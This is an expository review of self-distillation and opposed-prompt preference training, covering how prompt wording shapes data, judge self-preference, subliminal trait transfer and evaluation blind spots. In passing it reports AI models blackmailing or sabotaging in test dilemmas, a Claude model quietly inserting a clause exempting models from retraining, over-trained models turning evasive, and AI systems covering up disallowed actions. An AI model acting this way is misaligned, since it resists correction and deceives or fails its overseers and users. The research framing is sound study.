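*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) reports that a wrong solution works almost as well as a right one when used as context. For 500 problems, a frozen model assigned probabilities to the tokens of a student's attempt, first with a correct solution in its context and then with an incorrect one. The two solutions shifted the probabilities in nearly the same direction. By contrast, a student trained to imitate a wrong solution learns to copy every token, including the final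 mistake. This result is encouraging for self-generated data because it means the student does not necessarily learn the flaws in the context.

In other experiments, results depended heavily on what the teacher's context contained. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) included a task that required arithmetic in base 9. When the teacher was given a full worked answer, up to 89% of the student's calculations were in base 9. When the teacher was given only the final result, the share was below 4% for both teacher and student. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern for teaching new facts. The student reached 89% accuracy when the teacher was given both an article and a worked answer, and results were clearly worse when the teacher had only one of the two.

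These findings are consistent if the tasks differ in what the model lacks. When the model can already solve a problem some of the time, almost any solution may lead it to work better. When it lacks an unfamiliar convention or a new fact, that information has to be in the context. A phrase such as "giving a helpful response" contains neither, so training on it can help only with problems the model can already sometimes solve.

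The student's ability also matters. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes students that produced the right output in only 2.5% and 1.0% of attempts on two tasks. Their informed teachers predicted the next correct token 78.0% and 80.4% of the time when continuing a correct answer, but only 3.0% and 6.5% of the time when continuing the student's failed attempts, so they could offer little guidance there. Opposed prompts avoid this particular problem because the prompted model writes its own answers from the beginning.

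Results also depend on whether the teacher changes during training. When Ye and colleagues updated the teacher in step with the student, accuracy on a box-pushing puzzle was 18.8%, compared with 53.9% for a frozen teacher. On the medical questions, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 50.0% with a moving teacher and 56.8% with a frozen one. In the base 9 experiment, however, the student did only 7% of its calculations in base 9 with a frozen teacher, compared with 89% with a teacher that followed the student slowly. A slow teacher can build on the student's progress without also picking up its mistakes. DLMA and RLCD generate all their pairs before preference training starts, as a frozen teacher would, so they may miss some improvement.

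### Resistance to attempts at breaking the prompt

A trained model's behaviour can also be harder for users to override. A user can contradict a system prompt by adding more text to the model's input, but training changes the model's parameters, so there is no instruction to contradict.

Maiya and colleagues tested this with eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a deliberately harmful assistant, on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used prompts meant to break a superficial role-play. The trained characters stayed in character more reliably than the same characters produced by a system prompt or by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals while it answers. Scores on common benchmarks did not fall.

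This is only indirect evidence about opposed prompts, because a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers. After DPO, each trained model wrote 12,000 texts in character, mostly reflections on itself and some conversations with a copy of itself, and Maiya and colleagues then trained it to imitate those texts. The robustness could come from either DPO or this later training. They also revised the character descriptions after testing early models, so the results partly reflect the designers' judgement of finished answers.

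Robustness is useful only when the trained behaviour is the right one. Maiya and colleagues' harmful assistant went through the same training as the kind ones. A designer can correct a mistake in a system prompt and try again within minutes, but removing a side effect of training takes another round of training.

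## How the wording of the instructions shapes the result

RLCD's positive prompt for helpfulness, "(giving a helpful response)", takes a few seconds to write, and its four words don't describe most of what the trained model does for its users. Two possible explanations for this imply different limits on how far a model can exceed the designer's writing or the specification.

### Descriptions and pointers

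The description view holds that a specification contains only what the designer put into words. If a prompt asks for short, polite answers with a source, the best possible outcome on this view is a model whose answers always have those three properties. The model could still exceed the designer's writing, because giving such an answer about pensions takes knowledge that asking for one does not. But it could exceed the specification only by luck, so a designer who wants more has to write a longer or better list of properties.

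On the pointer view, a phrase selects a concept the model has already learned. The word "helpful" stands for everything the model has learned about helpfulness from its training text, including much that the designer would never think to list. The quality of this concept and how accurately the phrase picks it out then limit the quality of the preference data. A better model raises this limit even if the wording stays the same, and the data will commonly exceed the designer's specification.

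Developers rely at least partly on pointers. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". It explains that Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because human text plays such a large role in its training.

A pointer can also select the wrong thing. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model will take the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training text, that this may favour the perspectives best represented there, and that developers will find the problem hard to notice before release. A designer with an unusual idea of helpfulness is therefore likely to get data that reflects the usual idea. The result also depends on the model's ability. *Living constitutions* (2026) notes that AI feedback can only be as good as the model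 giving it, and the same should hold for a model's interpretation of a prompt.

If specifications work as descriptions, a specific principle should improve the behaviour it names and little else, and a vague phrase should achieve almost nothing. If they work as pointers, a vague phrase should improve behaviours that nobody listed, especially in capable models. Small changes in wording might also have large effects, because a different word can point to a different concept.

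### Changing the words in RLCD

Just mentioning politeness in the prompts taught Yang and colleagues' model to open most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry". They concede that such openings make an answer slightly more harmless, so the model had learned an easy way to follow the prompts. They also noticed that RLCD was sensitive to much smaller hints in the wording than AI feedback was, so they kept RLCD's prompts shorter and less detailed.

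Several of the sixteen phrase pairs for harmlessness also ask for helpful, honest or thoughtful answers. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced them with four pairs about harm alone: harmless and harmful, non-toxic and toxic, ethical and unethical, inoffensive and offensive. The trained model then often gave answers unrelated to the conversation, but GPT-4's judgments of harmlessness hardly changed. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD when LLaMA-7B generated the training data.

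| RLCD compared with | Sixteen mixed pairs | Four pairs about harm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.8 | 80.8 |
| AI feedback | 84.8 | 80.3 |
| Context distillation | 69.7 | 69.1 |

The AI feedback and context distillation models also received the narrower instructions, so the columns do not compare the two RLCD models with each other. Yang and colleagues do not report how many answers were irrelevant, so the size of the loss is unknown. But a designer who looked only at harmlessness scores would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

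Both views can explain the irrelevant answers. On the description view, the designer forgot to ask for relevance. On the pointer view, "helpful" had stood in for relevance and many other unwritten requirements, whereas an empty remark about the weather fully satisfies "harmless". Only the pointer view explains why the model mostly stayed on topic with the longer prompts, which never asked for relevance either.

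Narrow instructions cause the same trouble when a model judges finished answers. Yang and colleagues also tried AI feedback with LLaMA-30B as the judge, using a prompt whose worked examples came from earlier research and were all about harmlessness. The model trained on this feedback learned to apologise in reply to almost anything and say it was not sure how it could help. When asked how to make a deep-dish pizza, it answered that it knew how but that it would take a lot of time.

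Instructions can also fail because the model misinterprets their wording. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model, asked which answer is "less harmful", may pick the more harmful one simply because the question contains the word "harmful". They offer this as one possible reason why a reward model trained on LLaMA-7B's judgements agreed with human harmlessness labels only 35.6% of the time.

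### Why similar prompts matter more than a strong contrast

Yang and colleagues advise designers to prioritize making the two prompts look alike over making them sharply opposed. In their conversation tasks, some pairs of phrases differ only by a prefix, such as "(ethical response)" and "(unethical response)". They allowed larger differences for story outlines, where one pair contrasts "some interesting twists and turns" with "a very generic outline". Every outline prompt ends with "1.", so both answers begin as the first item of a numbered list.

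Their reason is that RLCD is good at amplifying a contrast, so a slight one is enough. Training also amplifies side effects, so a designer can train harder to make up for a weak contrast but not to remove an unwanted difference.

Suppose, for example, that a plain pair of prompts multiplies the odds of a harmless answer by 1.2 and the odds of an apology by 1.05, while a dramatic pair multiplies them by 3 and 2. In the ideal case, the plain pair at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of a harmless answer by about 6.2 and the odds of an apology by 1.6. The dramatic pair reaches the same harmlessness at $\beta=0.6$, but it multiplies the odds of an apology by 3.2.

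The plain prompts produce noisier labels than the dramatic ones. When one answer in a pair is harmless and the other is not, the dramatic prompts label the harmless one as chosen 75% of the time and the plain prompts only 55% of the time. A designer using the plain prompts therefore needs many more answer pairs before the errors average out. Yang and colleagues' ranking is practical advice from developing the method, and a designer with few queries might reasonably prefer a stronger contrast.

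Even when two prompts are similar, a single changed word might make the answers longer, ruder or more formal. The designer controls the wording, but the unwanted differences are in the answers, so it makes sense to compare the two sets of answers directly for length, common openings and anything else that is easy to count.

Matching the prompts doesn't resolve a conflict between the designer's own aims. One of RLCD's pairs sets "(harmless, helpful response)" against "(harmful, unhelpful response)", and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two aims sometimes conflict. Suppose that, compared with the negative phrase, the positive one triples the odds of a helpful answer and doubles the odds of a harmless one, and that the two traits vary independently. When a pair contains a helpful but harmful answer and a harmless but unhelpful one, the harmful one becomes the chosen answer 60% of the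 time. That priority comes from how strongly each word affects this particular model's output, not from the designer's decision. A designer who wants the opposite priority needs a pair of prompts that specifically addresses the conflict.

### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, ran a controlled comparison of the two kinds of specification, using AI feedback instead of opposed prompts. They studied five traits that a chat model might express: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and an insistence on having its own identity. One specification had four principles for each trait. The other had nine variations on "do what's best for humanity", such as asking which answer a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

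The same 175-billion-parameter judge model labelled the same pairs of answers under each specification. Kundu and colleagues then trained a reward model of the same size on each set of labels and tested both reward models on nine collections of questions, most with 1,000 items. Each question had one answer that expressed an unwanted trait and one that did not.

The specific principles did a little better on average, though the general ones came close on some traits. The general principles were weakest on identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, not far above chance. Kundu and colleagues suggest that an AI's claims to an identity are too loosely linked to the good of humanity for the principle to settle such cases. As the description view predicts, a list does better on the traits it includes, but that view does not explain why the general phrase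 came so close on traits it does not name.

The general principles did better than the specific ones on behaviour that neither specification targeted. Kundu and colleagues tested both on 500 pairs of answers for which four paid raters had agreed which answer was less harmful, in the everyday sense of toxic or unethical. A general-principles model trained on a wider range of questions even beat a reward model of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The nine general principles mention harm to humanity but not insults or advice on committing crimes, so the judge must have supplied those details from what it had learned. This is good evidence that the preference data can exceed the specification.

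The designers had other ways to influence the outcome, though. They chose questions that would bring out the five traits. For the wider version, they had a model invent further traits, kept those they found relevant, and generated 97,706 questions from them. The judge also saw worked examples of labelling. These choices gave the model a good deal of information about which aspects of "humanity's interests" the designers cared about.

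Kundu and colleagues also found that the general principles seemed to work only in the largest reward model, with a sharp improvement between 52 and 175 billion parameters. The specific principles led to a similar jump. Only the model learning from the labels varied in size, while the judge that read the principles always had 175 billion parameters. The result therefore shows that smaller models had trouble learning subtle distinctions from labels. The pointer view predicts that capable models get more out of a vague phrase, but this result doesn't show whether a smaller judge would have misunderstood the phrase.

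When Kundu and colleagues used the reward model in reinforcement learning, the general principles poorly specified how an assistant should behave overall. After 250 steps of training, raters found the new model as harmless as one trained with the original constitution, but with further training it became evasive. Asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it recommended consulting trusted human experts and offered to help with more basic tasks. Adding human comparisons for helpfulness to the reward model's training data solved the problem, and the resulting model was about as helpful as the one trained with the original constitution and nearly as harmless. RLCD failed in a similar way when its prompts addressed only harm.

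The models trained on general principles also stopped expressing opinions. They answered "No" when asked whether they would say that we should welcome immigrants, and did the same for almost any statement of belief on either side of an issue. In longer replies, one explained that AI systems should leave such questions to people. None of the nine principles calls for political neutrality, so whether this result exceeds the specification or is a side effect depends on whether the designer wanted a neutral assistant or a frank conversation partner.

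Kundu and colleagues conclude that both general and specific principles are useful, since specific ones allow finer control over particular harms. They also warn that a very short constitution "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model". *Living constitutions* argues that Constitutional AI has an advantage because people can read, cite and argue with its principles, but a phrase such as "best for humanity" leaves them little to argue about.

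A long list has a different weakness, because some of its principles may have no effect, and good average behaviour does not show which ones do. *C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows its individual principles.

### Adding reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect of wording in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could advance its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. They then generated many similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 of its own responses in which it had behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%.

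Next, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote its responses, then removed the instruction before training. They again discarded responses that showed bad behaviour, so this is context distillation with a filter. They tried separate instructions on honesty, transparency, deference to human decisions, social norms, uncertainty and protest against unjust rules. The best instruction combined all of these in three sentences and reduced the rate to about 3%. Because the filter removes a different number of responses each time, they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 responses per dataset and got similar results.

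The model behaved well in both datasets, so the improvement from 15% to 3% must come from something else in the responses. Without the instruction, the model turned down a chance to sabotage a competitor, but its response was mostly about its goals and the competitor's faults. With the instruction, it devoted more of its response to its ethical obligations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions alone.

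Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found a related weakness of filtering in experiments with Google's Gemini. For some small sets of queries, having a different model write the training answers stopped the trained model from blackmailing, but dropping those queries from the training data did not. Like a change of model, an instruction may succeed because it affects every answer, including those that no filter would catch.

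Kutasov and colleagues also used a bad instruction, a system prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They placed it in front of well-behaved responses during training, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour more than training without it did. In RLCD, a negative prompt produces examples to avoid, whereas here the model learns not to follow the prompt.

These experiments vary the wording of one prompt and have no rejected answers, so they do not directly settle how much wording matters with opposed prompts. A direct test would keep the queries, model and training fixed, replace only the two phrases, and compare the resulting models on the intended trait and likely side effects. Yang and colleagues came close when they switched from sixteen pairs to four, but they compared the resulting models with other methods instead of with each other.

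How a model uses the designer's text can matter as much as the text itself. Kutasov and colleagues built another dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model wrote a first answer under a system prompt that included a relevant part of Claude's constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside that part and rewrote its answer to fit it better. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the dilemmas, although the advice resembled the test much less. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with the rewriting step and 19% without it. In this case, then, having the right text in the prompt while writing the answer was not enough, and RLCD uses the designer's text only at that stage.

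### How far the lesson carries

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the test. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The constitution does not directly mention the test's dilemmas, so the model had to apply general statements to cases its designers had left out. This result supports the pointer view and counts as exceeding the specification, but it is an easy case, because any designer could have recognised blackmail without help and would have ruled it out if asked.

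The companion article, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, states that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 was trained on dilemmas much like those in the test, so its perfect score is weak evidence of a general improvement. Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

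Other researchers at Anthropic are less encouraged. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, the team judges that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions their rules did not allow. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI shares this concern about generalisation, calling it "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment" (quoted in *Alignment and distrust*, Reece, 2026).

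The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training data generalize to new situations better than others, mostly in older and smaller models and on a limited set of tests. Lindsey describes what alignment training usually achieves in practice. For a designer writing a short prompt, the pessimistic assessment is safer to rely on. A phrase in the prompt may lead the model to draw on a rich concept when it writes its training data, but the trained model may still apply that concept only to queries like those it was trained on.

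### Letting a model write the specification

If a prompt works by selecting a concept, a model might be better than a person at finding the words that select it. Models already do much of this work. Anthropic says several Claude models contributed to the constitution. For the advice dataset, people supplied the constitution and a short summary of the behaviour that worried them. Claude then derived a list of relevant principles, invented scenarios to test each one, and wrote the prompts.

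In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) handed even more of the work to AI agents. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, trained a model for about half an hour, and tried again based on its scores. They worked on ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse on the same benchmarks. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not help.

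In this setting, then, a model can replace and even exceed the designer's skill at devising training data. People still chose the ten failures and the benchmarks used to measure them. Chen and colleagues picked failures with public benchmarks so that no fallible human judge would have to decide whether a method worked. But someone had to decide what each benchmark rewards, and an automatic search will exploit anything that decision overlooked. If a program had optimised RLCD's phrases for GPT-4's harmlessness verdicts, for example, prompts that kept the model on topic would have scored almost the same as prompts that did not.

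Designers can also take their principles from other people. *C3AI* describes earlier projects that collected rules from the public and put them to a vote, or inferred principles from existing preference data. The human judgement then comes from the votes or labels, and the designer chooses only whom to ask.

A model that writes the specification may also add aims of its own. In a LessWrong post, *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026), a user describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to generate training documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction and retraining, even in extreme cases. Claude's prompts contained an exception that nobody had requested: a model could refuse a change to itself that it found abhorrent. After training, the model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it had seen, although the same technique worked for the other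 unusual beliefs Lundqvist tried to instil. When pressed, Claude replied that it had added the clause itself and that its notes recorded no reason. This is one user's anecdote, and the clause may have come from a habit of phrasing. Lundqvist discovered it only because the evaluation happened to test the behaviour it exempted.

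## Errors the model cannot see in its own answers

The designer can't catch the model's mistakes in areas where the model's judgement might exceed their own. Unless someone else checks the data, the only safeguards are the contrast between the two prompts and the model's evaluation of its own answers, and some errors get past both.

### Three fates of an error

Suppose people ask a model about medicines. Its designer knows no pharmacology and trains it with the phrases "(giving a helpful response)" and "(giving an unhelpful response)".

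Training does not remove an error that is equally common under both prompts. If the model has learned the false claim that antibiotics cure colds, the claim may appear in 30% of its answers about colds under either prompt. The chosen and rejected answers then contain the claim equally often, so the trained model repeats it about as often as the starting model did.

Training makes an error more common if it appears more often under the positive prompt than under the negative one, and rarer if it appears less often. For example, a model told to be helpful may name an exact dose when it would otherwise have sent the user to a pharmacist, and some of those doses will be wrong. Suppose wrong doses appear in 20% of answers under the positive prompt, 10% under the negative prompt and 15% without a prompt. If the answers differ in no other way, the ideal formula raises the share from 15% to 28% at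 $\beta=1$ and to 47% at $\beta=0.5$.

A designer may add a filter in which the model rereads its answers and discards those it rates as wrong. This can remove slips that the model detects on a second reading, such as a misplaced decimal point, but not errors that it also rates as correct. Suppose 70 of 100 answers give a children's dose that regulators have since lowered, and the other 30 are correct. If the model accepts 90% of the outdated answers and only 40% of the correct ones, it keeps 63 outdated answers and 12 correct ones. The filter has then raised the share of outdated answers from 70% to 84%.

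If the model repeats the belief about antibiotics under both prompts and also accepts it when judging answers, neither the contrast between the prompts nor the filter will correct it. Generating more pairs won't correct it either, because the data add no facts that the model and prompts lacked.

### Scoring answers with the prompts that produced them

DLMA's score $R$ works somewhat like a filter, comparing how strongly the positive prompt favours each of the two answers. Liu and colleagues treated a positive $R$ as a preference for the first answer and compared these preferences with the judgments of GPT-4 and of people. They did the same with the written verdicts of ordinary AI feedback. The table gives the percentage agreement on pairs the model wrote under opposed prompts and on pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

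| How the model judged | Own pairs, GPT-4 | Own pairs, people | Existing pairs, GPT-4 | Existing pairs, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLMA's score, Llama 2 7B | 77.4 | 79.4 | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| DLMA's score, Llama 2 13B | 81.6 | 80.4 | 54.4 | 53.6 |
| Written verdict, Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 56.8 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Written verdict, Llama 2 70B | 64.9 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The 7B model's score beat the written verdicts of a model ten times its size on its own pairs, but was barely better than chance on the existing pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers resemble one another in most respects, so the intended trait stands out, whereas texts from elsewhere differ in many ways.

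The 77.4% may reflect less judgement of quality than it seems to. As the derivation for opposed prompts showed, $R$ indicates which prompt probably wrote which answer, and at a score of 5 that probability is already 99.3%. Yet among pairs with scores between 0 and 10, GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's answer only 35% of the time, though some of the rest may have been ties. Above 30, the figure was 80%. A score can therefore show almost certainly which prompt wrote an answer and still be a poor guide to quality. Most of the scores were also positive, so always choosing the positive prompt's answer would have given the same result on most pairs. The comparison doesn't include that rule, so it is hard to tell how much the score adds.

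There is better evidence that the score adds something beyond the difference in prompts. Liu and colleagues also had the model write both answers under a single prompt, which left no such difference to recover, and GPT-4's agreement still rose with the score. In one of their examples, the model was asked for the easiest way to make someone cry. Under the positive prompt it suggested telling them you had never loved them, and under the negative prompt it suggested cutting onions. The score of −6 favoured the onion answer, reversing the order the prompts implied.

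So the score reflects some judgement, but only about how the two prompts differ. A false statement about antibiotics contributes nothing to $R$ if it is equally likely under both prompts, however dangerous it is.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

AI feedback has a different weakness if models favor their own writing. An early paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), tested three models that could tell their own texts from others' more than half the time. Fine-tuning the models to be better or worse at recognizing their own texts also changed how much they preferred them, and the two increased together linearly. This looked like bias, but the models' own texts might also have been better.

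*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are right to prefer their own answers, using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, seeing each pair in both orders. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, mostly with good reason. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen model was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was seldom wrong.

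The 86% is more worrying for a designer who relies on the model's verdict. A capable model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain are the ones it is most likely to favor in its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced this problem.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that self-preference is why models vote for their own wrong answers. A model probably finds it hard to judge answers to a question it got wrong, so it might back any wrong answer. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the substitute, it did not matter who wrote the answer.

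Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with 16 models and nine datasets, and found that this uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. In 44% of cases there was no bias, or a slight bias against the judge's own answer. Some self-preference remained, and on one set of open-ended questions it grew with model size. Qwen 2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters showed no surplus preference for their own worse answers, but the surplus was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. They found only limited evidence that reasoning before the verdict helps once the comparison includes their control.

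This null result rules out most of the suspected bias of models towards their own work, but that doesn't help much when filtering self-generated data. A judge that approves a wrong dose because the question is too hard for it does the same damage as one that approves it because it recognises its own style. When the judge wrote both answers, a simple preference for its own work can't bias the label, but a preference for familiar wording could, since one answer will usually be more typical of the model than the other. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes familiarity as one proposed cause of self-preference and calls the source of the remaining bias contested. If familiarity is the cause, self-judging pushes a model towards its most typical answers, including its most typical mistakes.

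### A judge's taste in its students

Self-preference can also reappear in the evaluation. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 queries and trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small models against each other.

The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student model gets from its own teacher with its average win rate from the two teachers in a contest. If its own teacher gives it 60% and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this excess over both students. For Mistral 7B students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

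| Relation of the judge to the data's writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer is a student of the judge, same queries | 19.3% |
| Writer is a student of the judge, new queries | 22.3% |
| Same series in one model family | 8.9% |
| Different series in one model family | 2.8% |

The effect did not appear for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whose score was −0.1% even though their own teachers judged them. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on subjective ones. The judges were about as accurate as guessing at recognising their own students, while a small classifier told the three students' texts apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style accounted for much of the judges' preference.

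The score also depended on the training method. It was 5.2% when Li and colleagues used DPO on pairs that the teacher had only labelled, and 23.6% when the student imitated the teacher's answers. This is reassuring for preference training, but in their DPO runs the student wrote the answers and a different model chose between them. When one model is generator, judge and student, the judge is as closely related to the data as it can be, so a win may partly mean that the student now writes more like the judge does under the positive prompt. Context distillation, which trains by imitation, is probably more prone to this than DLMA.

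### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading a sample of the pairs may not be enough to catch unwanted traits, because a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing anything except numbers, they trained a student, a copy of the same model, on the sequences. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model.

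Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. The effect weakened with too few or too many added parameters, and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on context. A student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers if it had the same system prompt in training and testing, and in 12.9% if the test had no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

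Preference labels can also carry traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write five number sequences for each query. A second copy, prompted to love cats, acted as judge. The researchers scored each sequence by its log-probability with the cat prompt minus its log-probability with a neutral prompt, then marked the highest-scoring sequence as chosen and the lowest as rejected. DPO on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9. The results were weaker for pandas.

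The score has the same form as DLMA's, but uses a cat prompt and a neutral prompt instead of an ethical and an unethical one. The student was trained only on the outcomes of comparisons between sequences it had generated, never on text from a cat-loving model.

A shared starting model may not be necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes picking pairs from an existing preference dataset by a similar score. A small model selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. The selected pairs looked unrelated to flattery, yet DPO on them made students more inclined to flatter than training on a random selection did. Pairs chosen this way can affect students built on other models.

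The most careful measurements suggest that such effects are common but small. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), student models wrote invented syllables or numbers, which were scored by a judge model that favoured a particular animal. Each student had a twin trained with a judge that favoured a different animal, so that changes common to both would cancel. Of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, type of text and animals, 17 showed a reliable shift towards the judge's animal. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by a few percent, and the animals that students named hardly changed. Judges from another model family had no detectable effect. But when judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, undesirable dispositions did appear in the students' answers.

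When one model writes the pairs, scores them and then trains on them, as in DLMA, the writer, the scorer and the student share a starting model, which is the most favourable condition for such transfer. The student can't catch from itself a trait that it already has and shows equally under both prompts, because that trait cancels. What it can pick up is anything else the two phrases evoke. One of RLCD's pairs contrasts "(simulating a very kind person)" with "(simulating a really evil person)". Answers about tax written in those two roles might differ in ways that no reader would notice but that training would still reinforce. (This is an inference, since none of these experiments used RLCD's prompts.)

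### What happens over repeated rounds

A designer can repeat the procedure, starting each round with the model trained in the previous one. If the prompts kept the same effect, the ideal formula would apply the ratio $P_+/P_-$ again each time, and three rounds at $\beta=1$ would equal one round at $\beta=1/3$. Over those three rounds, the wrong doses in the earlier example would rise from 15% of answers to 28%, 47% and then 67%.

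The contrast between the two prompts' answers probably shrinks over repeated rounds, because a model that has learned to behave well without a prompt has less room to improve when told to. Liu and colleagues ran DLMA for three rounds and asked GPT-4 to compare each model with its predecessor. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the first-round model won 55% of comparisons and lost 8%, the second won 33% and lost 23%, and the third won 21% and lost 18%. On a second set of harmlessness queries, the third-round model won 17% and lost 14%. Improvement had nearly stopped by then, which could mean that little was left to fix or that the remaining faults appeared equally under both prompts. GPT-4's verdicts can't distinguish these possibilities unless GPT-4 can detect the faults.

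The evidence on whether hidden biases keep growing is mixed. Magistrali and colleagues found that animal preferences transferred more strongly in a second round in some cases. Preference leakage hardly weakened when a student wrote the data for the next student, at 19.3% and 22.3% compared with 23.6% for direct training. Kim and Choi saw the signal strengthen in some combinations and reverse direction in others within single runs of 80 updates. These experiments cover two generations at most, too few to show a trend.

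Variety can fall within a single round. Yang and colleagues measured the share of neighbouring word pairs that were distinct in 10,000 words of answers to harmlessness queries. When LLaMA-7B wrote the training data, the share fell from 74.0% for the starting model to 42.5% for RLCD, which they attributed to refusals, often correct, that reused the same few phrases. When LLaMA-30B wrote the data, the share was 68.8%, and on helpfulness queries RLCD's answers were slightly more varied than the starting model's, at 80.9% against 76.5%. The method therefore does not always reduce variety, but where it does, a further round starts from less varied answers. A correct but unusual reply that the first round has made very rare will seldom appear in the next set of pairs, so training will seldom have a chance to favour it.

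### Evaluations that share the blind spot

A blind spot in the training data is harder to find if the evaluation shares it. Yang and colleagues chose RLCD's training settings by generating 1,000 answers with each candidate setting and keeping the one that scored highest on RLCD's own reward model. They did this to avoid assuming access to a better judge. But with LLaMA-7B's data, that reward model agreed with human preferences on 52.4% of harmlessness pairs and 64.4% of helpfulness pairs. Its harmlessness scores therefore had little connection to what people preferred, and settings that exploited its mistakes would have looked as good as settings that improved the answers.

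The final comparisons used GPT-4 and human raters, who were independent of the training, but the questions they answered were less independent. For harmlessness, GPT-4 had to say which answer was "more socially acceptable, ethical, or inoffensive", words that also appear in RLCD's positive prompts. This is a fair test of whether training produced the qualities named in the prompts, but it doesn't measure qualities the prompts left out. The human raters answered the same question and were advised to "just go with your initial reaction", so those who followed the advice would not have checked facts such as a dose.

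Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to rate harmlessness, helpfulness and detail, and to look for discrimination, illegality, insults, pornography and breaches of privacy. The list did not include factual accuracy. Their guidelines for human annotators covered violence, dignity, emotional support and stereotypes. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on 87.4% of pairs, but both could have missed a false claim stated confidently. Agreement was lower in Yang and colleagues' tests, mostly between 60% and 80%, and lowest where both answers were good.

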